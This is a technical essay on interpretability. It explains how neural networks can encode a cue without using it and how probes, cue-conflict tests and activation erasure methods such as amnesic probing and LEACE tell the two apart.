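# Learned models that encode a cue but do not use it

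## Cues, encoding and use: the basic notions

A neural network can hold information about its input that makes no difference to its output. Researchers sometimes find a property of a picture or sentence recorded in a network, change that property, and get the same answer. Psychologists have made a related claim about disoriented rats, chicks and young children, who seem to perceive a landmark but search as if it were absent.

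*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) presents the standard example as a thought experiment. An image classifier is trained to label photographs as cows or camels, and most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The classifier does well on these photographs but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to treat green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. To extend the example, suppose an engineer inspects the numbers inside the classifier and finds that they differ reliably between cow-shaped and camel-shaped animals, whatever the background. The classifier then encodes the information it needs to label the beach pictures correctly, but does not use it.

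Later authors sometimes treat the story as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, wrongly credits Beery and colleagues with training a network to tell camels from cows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a few cow photographs to a commercial image tagger, which gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in a pasture but left "cow" out of its top five labels for two animals by the sea. Their main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen, although the species and the region stayed the same. So surroundings strongly affect real classifiers. But these error rates don't show whether the network had encoded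 the animal and given it too little weight, or had never encoded it properly.

### How a network turns a picture into an answer

A neural network is a calculation arranged in steps, called layers. A picture enters as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in each colour. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations. The last part of the network, the readout, turns activations into an output, such as one score for "cow" and another for "camel".

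The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. For each training picture, a formula called the loss measures how far the output is from the correct label. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't refer to animals, so any weights that reduce the loss will do, including weights that rely on background colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes background colour as "a very easy signal to use" and adds that "it barely hurts the loss".

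*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) represents the animal as a signal of size 0.01 and the background as a signal of size 1, and the two match in 95 to 99% of examples. The simplest possible network multiplies each signal by one weight and adds the results. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the signal it multiplies, so a single step moves the background's weight 100 times as far as the animal's. Each weight then multiplies its own signal again, so the background's contribution to the score grows 10,000 times as fast as the animal's.

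The usual way to check a network is to hold back some of the pictures at random and test it on those. But the held-back cows stand in pastures too, so a network that follows shape and a network that follows grass both pass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy case in which stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. A network could tell them apart equally well by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Their small network scored well on held-back images but fell to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. A test on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as the picture of a cow on a beach, is called an out-of-distribution test.

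### Cue, encoding, use

A cue is a property of the input that carries information about the correct response. Shape and background are both cues in the training photographs. How informative a cue is depends on the setting. Background predicts species well in the training set but not at all on a beach where cows and camels are equally common. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct response in training but not in the conditions where people want the model to work.

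A network encodes a cue if someone can recover the cue's value from the network's activations. Researchers usually do this by training a probe, a small separate model that takes the activations as input. Anyone who says a network encodes a cue has to specify the layer, because the raw pixels already contain everything in the picture.

A network uses a cue if changing the cue, or the network's internal encoding of it, changes the output in the way the cue's meaning predicts. For example, replacing a cow's outline with a camel's should push the answer towards "camel". If the edit only makes the answer erratic, it has disturbed the network, which is weaker evidence of use. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives a looser formal definition, under which a classifier uses a property if setting the property to one value rather than another changes the distribution of predictions,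 in any direction.

Su and Zhang also give a very short proof that a property can be perfectly recoverable and entirely unused, which can be restated with cows and camels. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and the second is +1 for green ground and −1 for sand. The readout outputs "cow" if the second number is positive and "camel" otherwise. A probe can recover the shape from the first number without error, but changing the shape can't change the output, because the readout gives that number a weight of zero. A cow on a beach produces (+1, −1), so the readout outputs "camel".

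Neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the information an observer could decode from a neural system and the information later stages of the system actually decode. The paper gives the example of human vision, where signals about an object's category appear widely across the visual system, but only some of them predict how people categorise the object.

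### Four cases

If we distinguish encoding a cue from using it, a network can relate to a cue in four ways. When the cue is the animal's shape, "shown alone" means an animal on a plain grey background, "removed" means a landscape with the animal blanked out, and "in conflict" means a cow on sand.

| Case | Cue shown alone | Cue removed, other cues left in | Cue in conflict with another |
|---|---|---|---|
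| Not encoded | Answer does not depend on the cue | No change | Answer follows the other cue |
| Encoded but unused | Answer does not depend on the cue | No change | Answer follows the other cue |
| Used only when no other cue is present | Answer follows the cue | No change | Answer follows the other cue |
| Used together with other cues | Answer follows the cue | Same answer if the other cues are strong, with a weaker score behind it | The cue with more weight usually wins, by a smaller margin than it would alone |

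The top two rows are identical, so no test of behaviour can distinguish a cue that the network does not encode from one that it encodes but does not use. This is why researchers examine the network's internals. A successful probe rules out only the top row. A failed probe is less conclusive than it seems. Su and Zhang list three possible explanations for one: the activations lack the signal, the probe is too weak to find it, or the sample is too small for the effect to show. The table has no row for a cue that the network uses without encoding, because the output comes from the activations and anything that affects it must pass through them, whether or not a given probe detects it.

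The difference between the bottom rows is easy to miss in practice. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In one version, every training picture paired the bird with its matching background. They then tested all four combinations of bird and background, and accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same measure rose to 94%.

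This network uses the bird. It can answer correctly from the bird alone, which excludes the top two rows. A network that followed the background whenever there was one would have scored close to zero on the mismatched pictures, and this one did better. Kirichenko and colleagues found, in a network trained on Waterbirds, that the score for a whole picture was roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. That fits the bottom row, where the bird counts but the background often outweighs it.

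The result depends on what the network learned before training on Waterbirds. These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the standard version of the task, where about 95% of training pictures match, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the readout on a balanced set of pictures, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. When they left out the ImageNet stage, the same retraining raised accuracy on the same task from 6.9% to 53.9%, just above the 50% expected by chance. That second network probably belongs near the top row.

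### What an unused cue is easily confused with

Sometimes the learner cannot detect the cue at all. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to learn a maze by fine differences in wall colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the skill once the experimenters controlled for odour. For a network, the obstacle may lie in the architecture or in the data. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) distinguishes whether training makes information identifiable in principle from whether that information enters the network's internal state. Friction, for example, is never visible in a single frame, but motion over time reveals it. A model trained only to predict the next token (the next item in a sequence) did not accumulate that kind of statistic, but the same type of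 model did when it was also trained to predict the friction coefficient directly. Extra supervision does not help if the information was never identifiable.

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) shows that a network may also fail to encode a cue it is able to learn. The inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string carried an easy cue, which a single layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard cue, which takes several layers. In every condition, the hard cue agreed with the correct label 90% of the time. When the easy cue did not predict the label, the network relied on the hard cue, so it was able to learn it. When the easy cue agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network preferred it, even though the hard cue was more reliable. Decoders could reliably recover the hard cue only from networks that were using it.

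A network may also be right not to use a property it encodes. In the same experiment, the easy property stayed fairly decodable even when it agreed with the label only half the time and so carried no information about it. Leaving it unused was correct, and strictly speaking it was no longer a cue for that task. A property can also be redundant. A model that predicts a pendulum's next position from its full current state does not need the pendulum's energy, which Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, could decode almost perfectly and found to be inert. Calling a cue underused therefore requires a standard for how much the model should have used it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the statistically optimal classifier for the same data as their standard and count only departures from it as bias. This is necessary because, when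 two cues are correlated, even the optimal classifier relies somewhat on the less reliable one.

If every cow in the cow classifier's training images stands on grass, shape is redundant during training, and the network can ignore it without increasing the training loss. Ignoring shape becomes a fault when the network has to recognize a cow on a beach. Whether an unused cue is a defect therefore depends on the conditions in which the model is meant to be used, which the training data do not specify.

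Finally, a network may use a cue on some inputs and not on others. In the third row of the table, use depends on whether a second cue is present, but it could depend on any property of the input. A classifier might rely on horns when the animal faces the camera and on no feature of the head otherwise. An experimenter who averages over a thousand pictures, of which twenty show the animal facing the camera, will find an effect close to zero and may report the cue as unused, so a claim that a cue is unused needs to state which inputs it covers.

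### Two inferences

People who work with this kind of evidence are drawn to two conclusions that it does not directly license.

When a probe recovers shape from a network's activations, the network encodes shape, but it does not logically follow that the network uses shape to classify, as Su and Zhang's two-number example shows. The inference from "encoded" to "used" may still usually be correct. Whether it is depends on how often trained networks encode a cue without using it. That is an empirical question, and so is what in their training causes this.

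A system's failure to act on a cue it registers does not show that the process in charge is a separate module without access to the cue. Psychologists call such a module encapsulated, meaning that it cannot draw on information that the same system holds elsewhere and uses for other tasks. A readout that gives shape a weight of zero behaves, on every picture, exactly as if it had no access to shape, yet the weight may be zero only because nothing in training favored raising it. Kirichenko and colleagues changed only the readout of their ImageNet-trained network, and it then correctly classified most of the birds on mismatched backgrounds, which had caused most of its errors. To establish encapsulation, an investigator would have to show that the system uses the cue for some other task, and that the failure persists after training has strongly rewarded the process for using the cue.

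## Encoding: what a probe can and cannot show

To find out whether the cow classifier encodes the animal's shape, a researcher freezes its weights, runs a few thousand photographs through it, and records the activations at one layer, say 512 numbers per photograph. She labels each list of numbers with the value of the cue, "cow-shaped" or "camel-shaped". She sets some of the labeled lists aside, fits a probe to the rest, and scores the probe on the lists she set aside. The probe is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "cow-shaped" if the total is positive.

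For a cue with a few discrete values, the score is accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. For a continuous cue, such as the animal's height in the picture, the probe is a linear regression and the score is R², the share of the cue's variance that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average every time.

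A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low on its own. If 88% of the photographs show cows, a probe that always answers "cow-shaped" will score about as well. Belinkov also points out that the score depends on the network, the network's training data, the probe, and the probe's training data. Only the first two affect what the network encodes.

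### Decodable by which probe?

Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The cue is present when exactly one unit is 1 (the exclusive-or of a and b), so the two units together fully determine the cue's value.

A linear probe computes w₁a + w₂b + c. It classifies all four inputs correctly only if this total is positive for (1,0) and (0,1) and negative for (0,0) and (1,1). But each pair of totals adds up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which can't be both positive and negative, so no linear probe gets all four right. A line drawn by hand can get three right. Logistic regression, the standard fitting method, does worse because its loss is lowest when every weight is zero. The probe then gives each input a probability of one half and scores 50%.

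A probe with one hidden layer scores 100%. One hidden unit computes a + b, and another computes a + b − 1, with negative results set to zero. Subtracting twice the second result from the first gives 1 when exactly one of a and b is on, and 0 otherwise. The hard cue in Hermann and Lampinen's strings needed this kind of computation.

A nonlinear probe can decode the cue from this layer, but a linear probe cannot. A linear readout attached directly to this layer therefore could not use the cue, though a network with another layer in between could. The gap also appears in real models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

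An ideal probe of unlimited power would tell us nothing about the network, because it would do at least as well on the raw pixels as on any layer. Such a probe would measure the mutual information between activations and cue, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, however much work it takes to get from one to the other. Processing can never increase mutual information, so no layer can have more of it with the animal's shape than the pixels have. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), as Belinkov recounts, nevertheless argues that researchers should always use the most powerful probe available, because a stronger probe estimates mutual information better.

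Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the limit on work into the definition. Let V be the family of probes an observer may use, X the activations and Y the cue. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average surprise that any probe in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y | x)

Usable information is the drop in uncertainty when the observer gets to see the activations:

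I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

In the exclusive-or case, H_V(Y) is 1 bit. For linear probes, H_V(Y | X) is also 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. For probes with a hidden layer, the usable information is 1 bit. If the network computes the two hidden units in its next layer, linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit. Making information more usable is a fair description of what a network's layers are for. Xu and colleagues also show that for linear regression under a fixed-variance Gaussian model, usable information equals R² times the variance of the cue, up to scaling, so the two ordinary probe scores belong to the same family of measures.

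### When the probe does the learning

Held-out data protect against a probe that memorizes individual examples, but not against one that memorizes something the examples share. For instance, held-out text contains mostly the same words as the training text, so a probe for parts of speech can do well by memorizing each word's most common tag.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can become by memorizing. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from the representations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of the word, so "cat" might always be an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these tags because they were made up after it was trained, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined selectivity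 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer above the word vectors | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 97.2 − 80.6 = 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with one that has a large hidden layer raises the score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the made-up ones, so the extra capacity is used almost entirely to memorize. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of score can also reverse their order. The linear probe scored 97.2 on this layer and 96.6 on the next one up, but its selectivity was 26.0 on this layer and 31.4 on the next, probably because word identity is easier to read off the lower layer.

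A selectivity of 26.0 means that this kind of probe could have memorized a good deal, but it does not show that the probe did, so the accuracy cannot be split into 26 points from ELMo and 71 from the probe. The control score may also come partly from the activations, because the random tags follow word identity and the activations may record word identity clearly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts the labels by prompting a language model. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

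Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured description length instead. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already have a probe that assigns probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ given activation xᵢ, the message takes −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) bits. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

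Voita and Titov tried two ways of charging for it. The variational code adds the cost of describing the probe's weights:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after fitting, and KL measures how many bits it takes to get from one to the other. The online code charges for the probe indirectly. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with no probe at all, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both of them train a probe on those labels, Alice uses it to send the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and so on:

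L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose a probe predicts a cue with two values from 1,000 photographs. If it gives each correct label a probability of one half for the first 100 examples and 0.99 after that, the first 100 labels take 100 bits to encode and the other 900 take about 13, for a total of about 113. If a second probe stays at one half for 800 examples before reaching 0.99, the total is about 803. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the second has a longer code length because it needed more examples to get there.

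Accuracy and description length can give opposite results, as they do for ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence. A word's real tag can vary with context but its random tag never does, so the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), and selectivity would be negative. The variational code was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits against 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

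Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) observe in *Conditional probing* that someone still has to choose the kind of probe, and a good description length doesn't remove that choice. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting accuracy against complexity over a range of probes, since a researcher can game either measure alone.

### When the cue was there before training

A network with random weights scrambles its input but preserves information about it. Hermann and Lampinen used pictures of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, and fitted linear decoders to an untrained image network. The decoders identified the large letter and the small one from the network's last convolutional layer more than 60% of the time, where chance is 1 in 23. Voita and Titov replaced every weight in ELMo above the word vectors with random values, and their probe's accuracy on parts of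 speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Description length differed more, at 209 kilobits for the trained model and 273 for the random one.

When a probe also recovers the cue well from an untrained network, that result undermines the claim that training put the cue there. It doesn't show that the cue is not encoded, because even an untrained network encodes whatever a probe can recover from it. People often claim both that a model encodes a cue and that it learned to do so in training.

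Subtracting the baseline score is the obvious correction, and it can go badly wrong. Hewitt and colleagues describe a layer that encodes parts of speech only where the word itself leaves them open. Few words are ambiguous in this way, so a probe on the layer scores below a probe on plain word vectors and the difference comes out negative, even though the layer holds exactly what the word vectors lack. Their remedy is to give the baseline B to both probes:

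conditional score = score from (B and the layer) − score from (B alone)

ELMo's two upper layers held 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information about coarse parts of speech when measured by plain subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits when measured with conditioning. Half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the word vectors already supplied.

### When the probe reads something else

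If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in 95% of the photographs, the probe for animal shape can score 95% on held-out photographs by reading only ground colour. The control task does not reveal this. When the researcher gives each photograph a random label, the probe scores about 50% on new photographs, so its selectivity is still high, at 45 points. Because a correlated property can produce high selectivity, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, is too generous in treating it as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

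A decorrelated test set, in which cows and camels appear equally often on grass and on sand, fixes this. A probe that reads the ground scores only 50% on it. The researcher should also balance the photographs that train the probe. If animal and ground are correlated in those photographs, the probe may learn to read ground colour even when the activations also encode shape. It would then fail the balanced test because of how she trained it, and she would wrongly conclude that the network does not encode shape.

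According to *Probes and Validity*, a set of online notes, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested grammar probes on sentences in which they had replaced the content words with invented ones. If a probe does much worse on these nonsense sentences, it was probably relying on which words plausibly go together.

Where balancing isn't possible, a researcher can build the suspected correlate into the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284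 in one language model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Position can't explain these margins, but some other correlate might.

### Properties the task never needed

Early probing studies often inferred how a network does its task from a good probe score. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested that inference on networks trained to judge whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For one experiment, they kept only training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks tell the pairs apart. They then probed the trained networks for tense on separate data containing both tenses. The probe's training and test sets used different verbs so that the probe could not rely on memorizing them.

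For a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence, the probe recovered tense 82.79% of the time after past-tense training and 82.93% after training on an equally large sample of unrestricted pairs. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In networks trained on the full data, starting from random word vectors instead reduced accuracy from 82.48% to 61.4%. With random vectors, the two training conditions still gave similar accuracy, 63.07% for past-tense training and 63.75% for unrestricted training.

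This result is weaker than it first appears, because tense never varied in the restricted training set, so training did not reward the network for either keeping or discarding it. Ravichander and colleagues' artificial task is better evidence because the irrelevant feature varied. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and the experimenters inserted a "c" later in half of the strings at random. A probe detected the "c" well above chance even though it was useless for the task, but smaller networks kept less of it.

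Hermann and Lampinen later trained image networks on one feature and found that the irrelevant features were still decodable above chance, but less so than before training. Training therefore removes some of the information a network doesn't need, and part of what a probe finds may be left over from the starting weights. Belinkov cites a study by Lovering and colleagues (2021) in which models' predictions tended to follow the properties that were easier to extract, as measured by description length. If that result holds widely, decodability is evidence that a model uses a property, though far from proof.

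Other studies also show that what a probe decodes can differ from what a model uses. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found that the units that probes identify as most informative in four image networks only partly overlap with the units whose removal hurts performance. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the features best aligned with a language model's true-or-false probe were poor guides to what drives the model's behaviour. Features selected partly by activity level changed that behaviour nearly three times as often. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a property that a probe decodes perfectly at all 32 layers of a model, although the causal effect is concentrated in a small part of the model. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind current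 language models, but the gap they identified is not limited to older networks.

### The word "represented"

Researchers disagree about whether a network that encodes shape but does not use it "represents" shape. Much probing work makes the strong assumption, spelled out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. Many philosophers think representation requires more than this. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age, yet few people would say that the tree represents its age to itself.

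Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. In his example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it. Only the information about the streets affects where the map's owner walks, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. An earlier proposal by Harding (2023), which Yetman discusses, ties use to a particular task and also requires that the state be capable of misrepresenting.

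Error is, I think, where the decodability view is weakest, and a small example brings it out.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a small network that judges, among other things, whether two faces show the same expression. When its internal state for "same" is active for two different expressions and the network then gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that the network misrepresented the faces, and this helps explain the mistake. Decodability alone can't support that description. If a probe decodes "camel-shaped" from the activations for a cow, either the network or the probe could be wrong, and we can tell which only by checking how the network's later steps use those activations.

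Requiring use for representation has the awkward consequence that a layer can gain a representation without any change in its activations. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the readout of their bird classifier, so every earlier activation stayed the same. If the readout had ignored the bird's shape before retraining and relied on it afterward, the retraining would have created a representation of shape in an earlier, unchanged layer. Defenders of the requirement can accept this, since they take representation to depend on the role a state plays. But "represented and unused" then becomes a contradiction, and they need another word for what the probe found before the retraining. Yetman's conditions don't commit him to this consequence. He claims that they are jointly sufficient, stays neutral on whether they are necessary, and leaves open whether "can exploit" covers what a system could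 do after more training.

Much of this is a choice of vocabulary, and "encoded" and "used" are enough to describe the facts. But whatever vocabulary we choose, the strong decodability claim has to limit the probe. The choice also matters when someone cites a representation to explain an answer. "It answered 'cow' because it represents the animal's shape" is a claim about what caused the answer. A probe doesn't change the network's computation, so testing that claim requires an experiment that changes the activations, for instance by removing the direction the probe reads.

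## Use: cue-conflict tests and interventions inside the network

The most direct way to test whether a network uses a cue is to edit the picture, by showing the cue alone, removing it, or putting it in conflict with another cue. Psychologists run the same kind of conflict test on animals.

### Changing the picture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur. They had 97 people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet sort the same pictures into 16 categories.

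People and networks almost always chose the right category when the pictures showed texture alone, such as a patch of elephant skin. The networks did much worse than the people when the pictures showed only shape, as a black silhouette or a line drawing. This suggests that the networks make little use of shape, although they had never trained on silhouettes, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar kind of picture whichever cues it relies on. Removing a cue from a picture can cause the same problem, because the edited picture may be unlike anything in the training set.

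So Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 conflict pictures, which look more like ordinary photographs. They used style transfer, a method that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce things like a cat with elephant skin. They counted only the answers that matched one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet).

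The ResNet-50 architecture can learn to classify by shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A new ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. Training on ordinary ImageNet had not required the network to learn much about overall shape, because small patches were often enough to classify the pictures. A modified ResNet-50 that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but only 10.0% of the repainted ones.

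A network can use shape and still have a low shape bias, because the score counts only which cue each answer matches. A network that ignored shape would name the shape category only by luck, when it misread the texture. ResNet-50's score of 22% therefore probably means that it uses shape but usually gives it too little weight to determine the answer. The score also leaves out answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 22 shape answers and 78 texture answers on 100 pictures gets the same score as one that gives 11 and 39 and matches neither cue on the other 50.

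The conflict pictures are also flawed. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which style transfer copied recognisable contours along with the texture, so a network could give the "texture" answer by recognising a shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour one at a time instead of forcing a choice between cues. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning small contours, and that modern training methods and newer architectures substantially reduce this reliance. Networks for ordinary photographs relied most on shape and those for medical images on colour, while those for satellite and aerial images relied more heavily on texture.

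The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a "bottle texture", but a network that recognises one of those bottles is using local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with networks relying more on small-scale detail than on an object's overall outline.

### Removing the cue from the activations

Editing the picture can't show whether a network fails to encode a cue or encodes it but doesn't use it. To tell these apart, an experimenter also has to find activations that carry the cue, change them, and let the rest of the network run as usual.

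The simplest intervention is to ablate a unit by setting it to zero, but this can miss a cue that the network uses. Suppose that two units, h₁ and h₂, both equal 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and that the output is max(h₁, h₂). For a cow, the output stays at 1 if either unit is ablated alone, and falls to 0 only if both are. Someone who tests the units one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the output depends only on them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence of a related problem in large language models, where some components stay inactive until another component is ablated and then perform its function.

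Cues often lie along a direction that involves many units at once. To remove a direction u of length 1 from the activations h, the experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Here u·h means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The network in Su and Zhang's proof represents an input with two numbers, the first for the animal's shape and the second for the ground. Removing u = (1, 0) changes the representation of a cow on a beach from (+1, −1) to (0, −1). A probe can then no longer recover the shape, but the readout still outputs "camel".

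In a larger network, removing one direction usually leaves others that also carry the cue. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore remove directions repeatedly. They train a linear probe, remove the directions it relies on, and train a new probe on what is left, stopping when the probe's accuracy is no more than one point above that of always giving the most common answer. They applied this to the activations from which BERT, an early language model, predicts words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

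| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.00 | 11.44 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34 | 31.76 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Type of named entity | 93.53 | 86.09 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.12 | 59.25 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
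| End of a phrase | 83.09 | 58.51 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

Removing part-of-speech information from BERT lowers its accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowers it by less than 5. This is good evidence that BERT uses part of speech or something closely tied to it. Elazar and colleagues draw the same conclusion about grammatical relations, but the evidence is much weaker. To remove grammatical relations, they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy almost as much. They also gave BERT each removed property back as an extra input and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 97.26% for part of speech but only to 73.78% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information.

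Phrase boundaries look like an encoded but unused cue when BERT can see the word it is predicting. A probe recovers them well and removing them does no harm, but BERT is right 94% of the time in this experiment because the word is visible. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word hidden, as it usually is in BERT's training, and accuracy then started at 57.71%. Removing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.82 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.52, compared with 0.25 and 0.44 for random directions. Those effects are small, but they are about three times the size of the control. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

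### Erasing as little as possible

Repeated projection removed 36 directions to erase a property with only two values. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, showed how to do it with a much smaller edit. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the cue. Their method makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

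r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula first subtracts the average μ from the activation x. W then rescales the result so that every direction varies equally and no two are correlated, P keeps only the part that correlates with the cue, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Finally, the formula subtracts the result from x. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that this removes at most one direction for a cue with two values. If the activations already average zero, vary equally in every direction, and no two directions are correlated, the rescaling does nothing. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that LEACE then reduces to the simple projection above.

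LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a network are not linear. In the layer from the previous section, a cue is present when exactly one of two units is on. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) whether the cue is present or absent, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. The output therefore stays the same, even though the next layer can compute the cue and use it.

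*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a similar gap, where no linear classifier can recover a cue from the data as a whole, but the cue can still be recovered within one class of the task. For example, a unit might equal +1 for cows on grass and camels on sand, and −1 for cows on sand and camels on grass. If all four combinations are equally common, the unit averages zero on both grass and sand, but among cows alone its value identifies the ground without error.

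A later layer can also rebuild a cue from information that the erasure left behind. To address this, Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE to every layer in turn, a method they call concept scrubbing.

### Swapping the cue between two inputs

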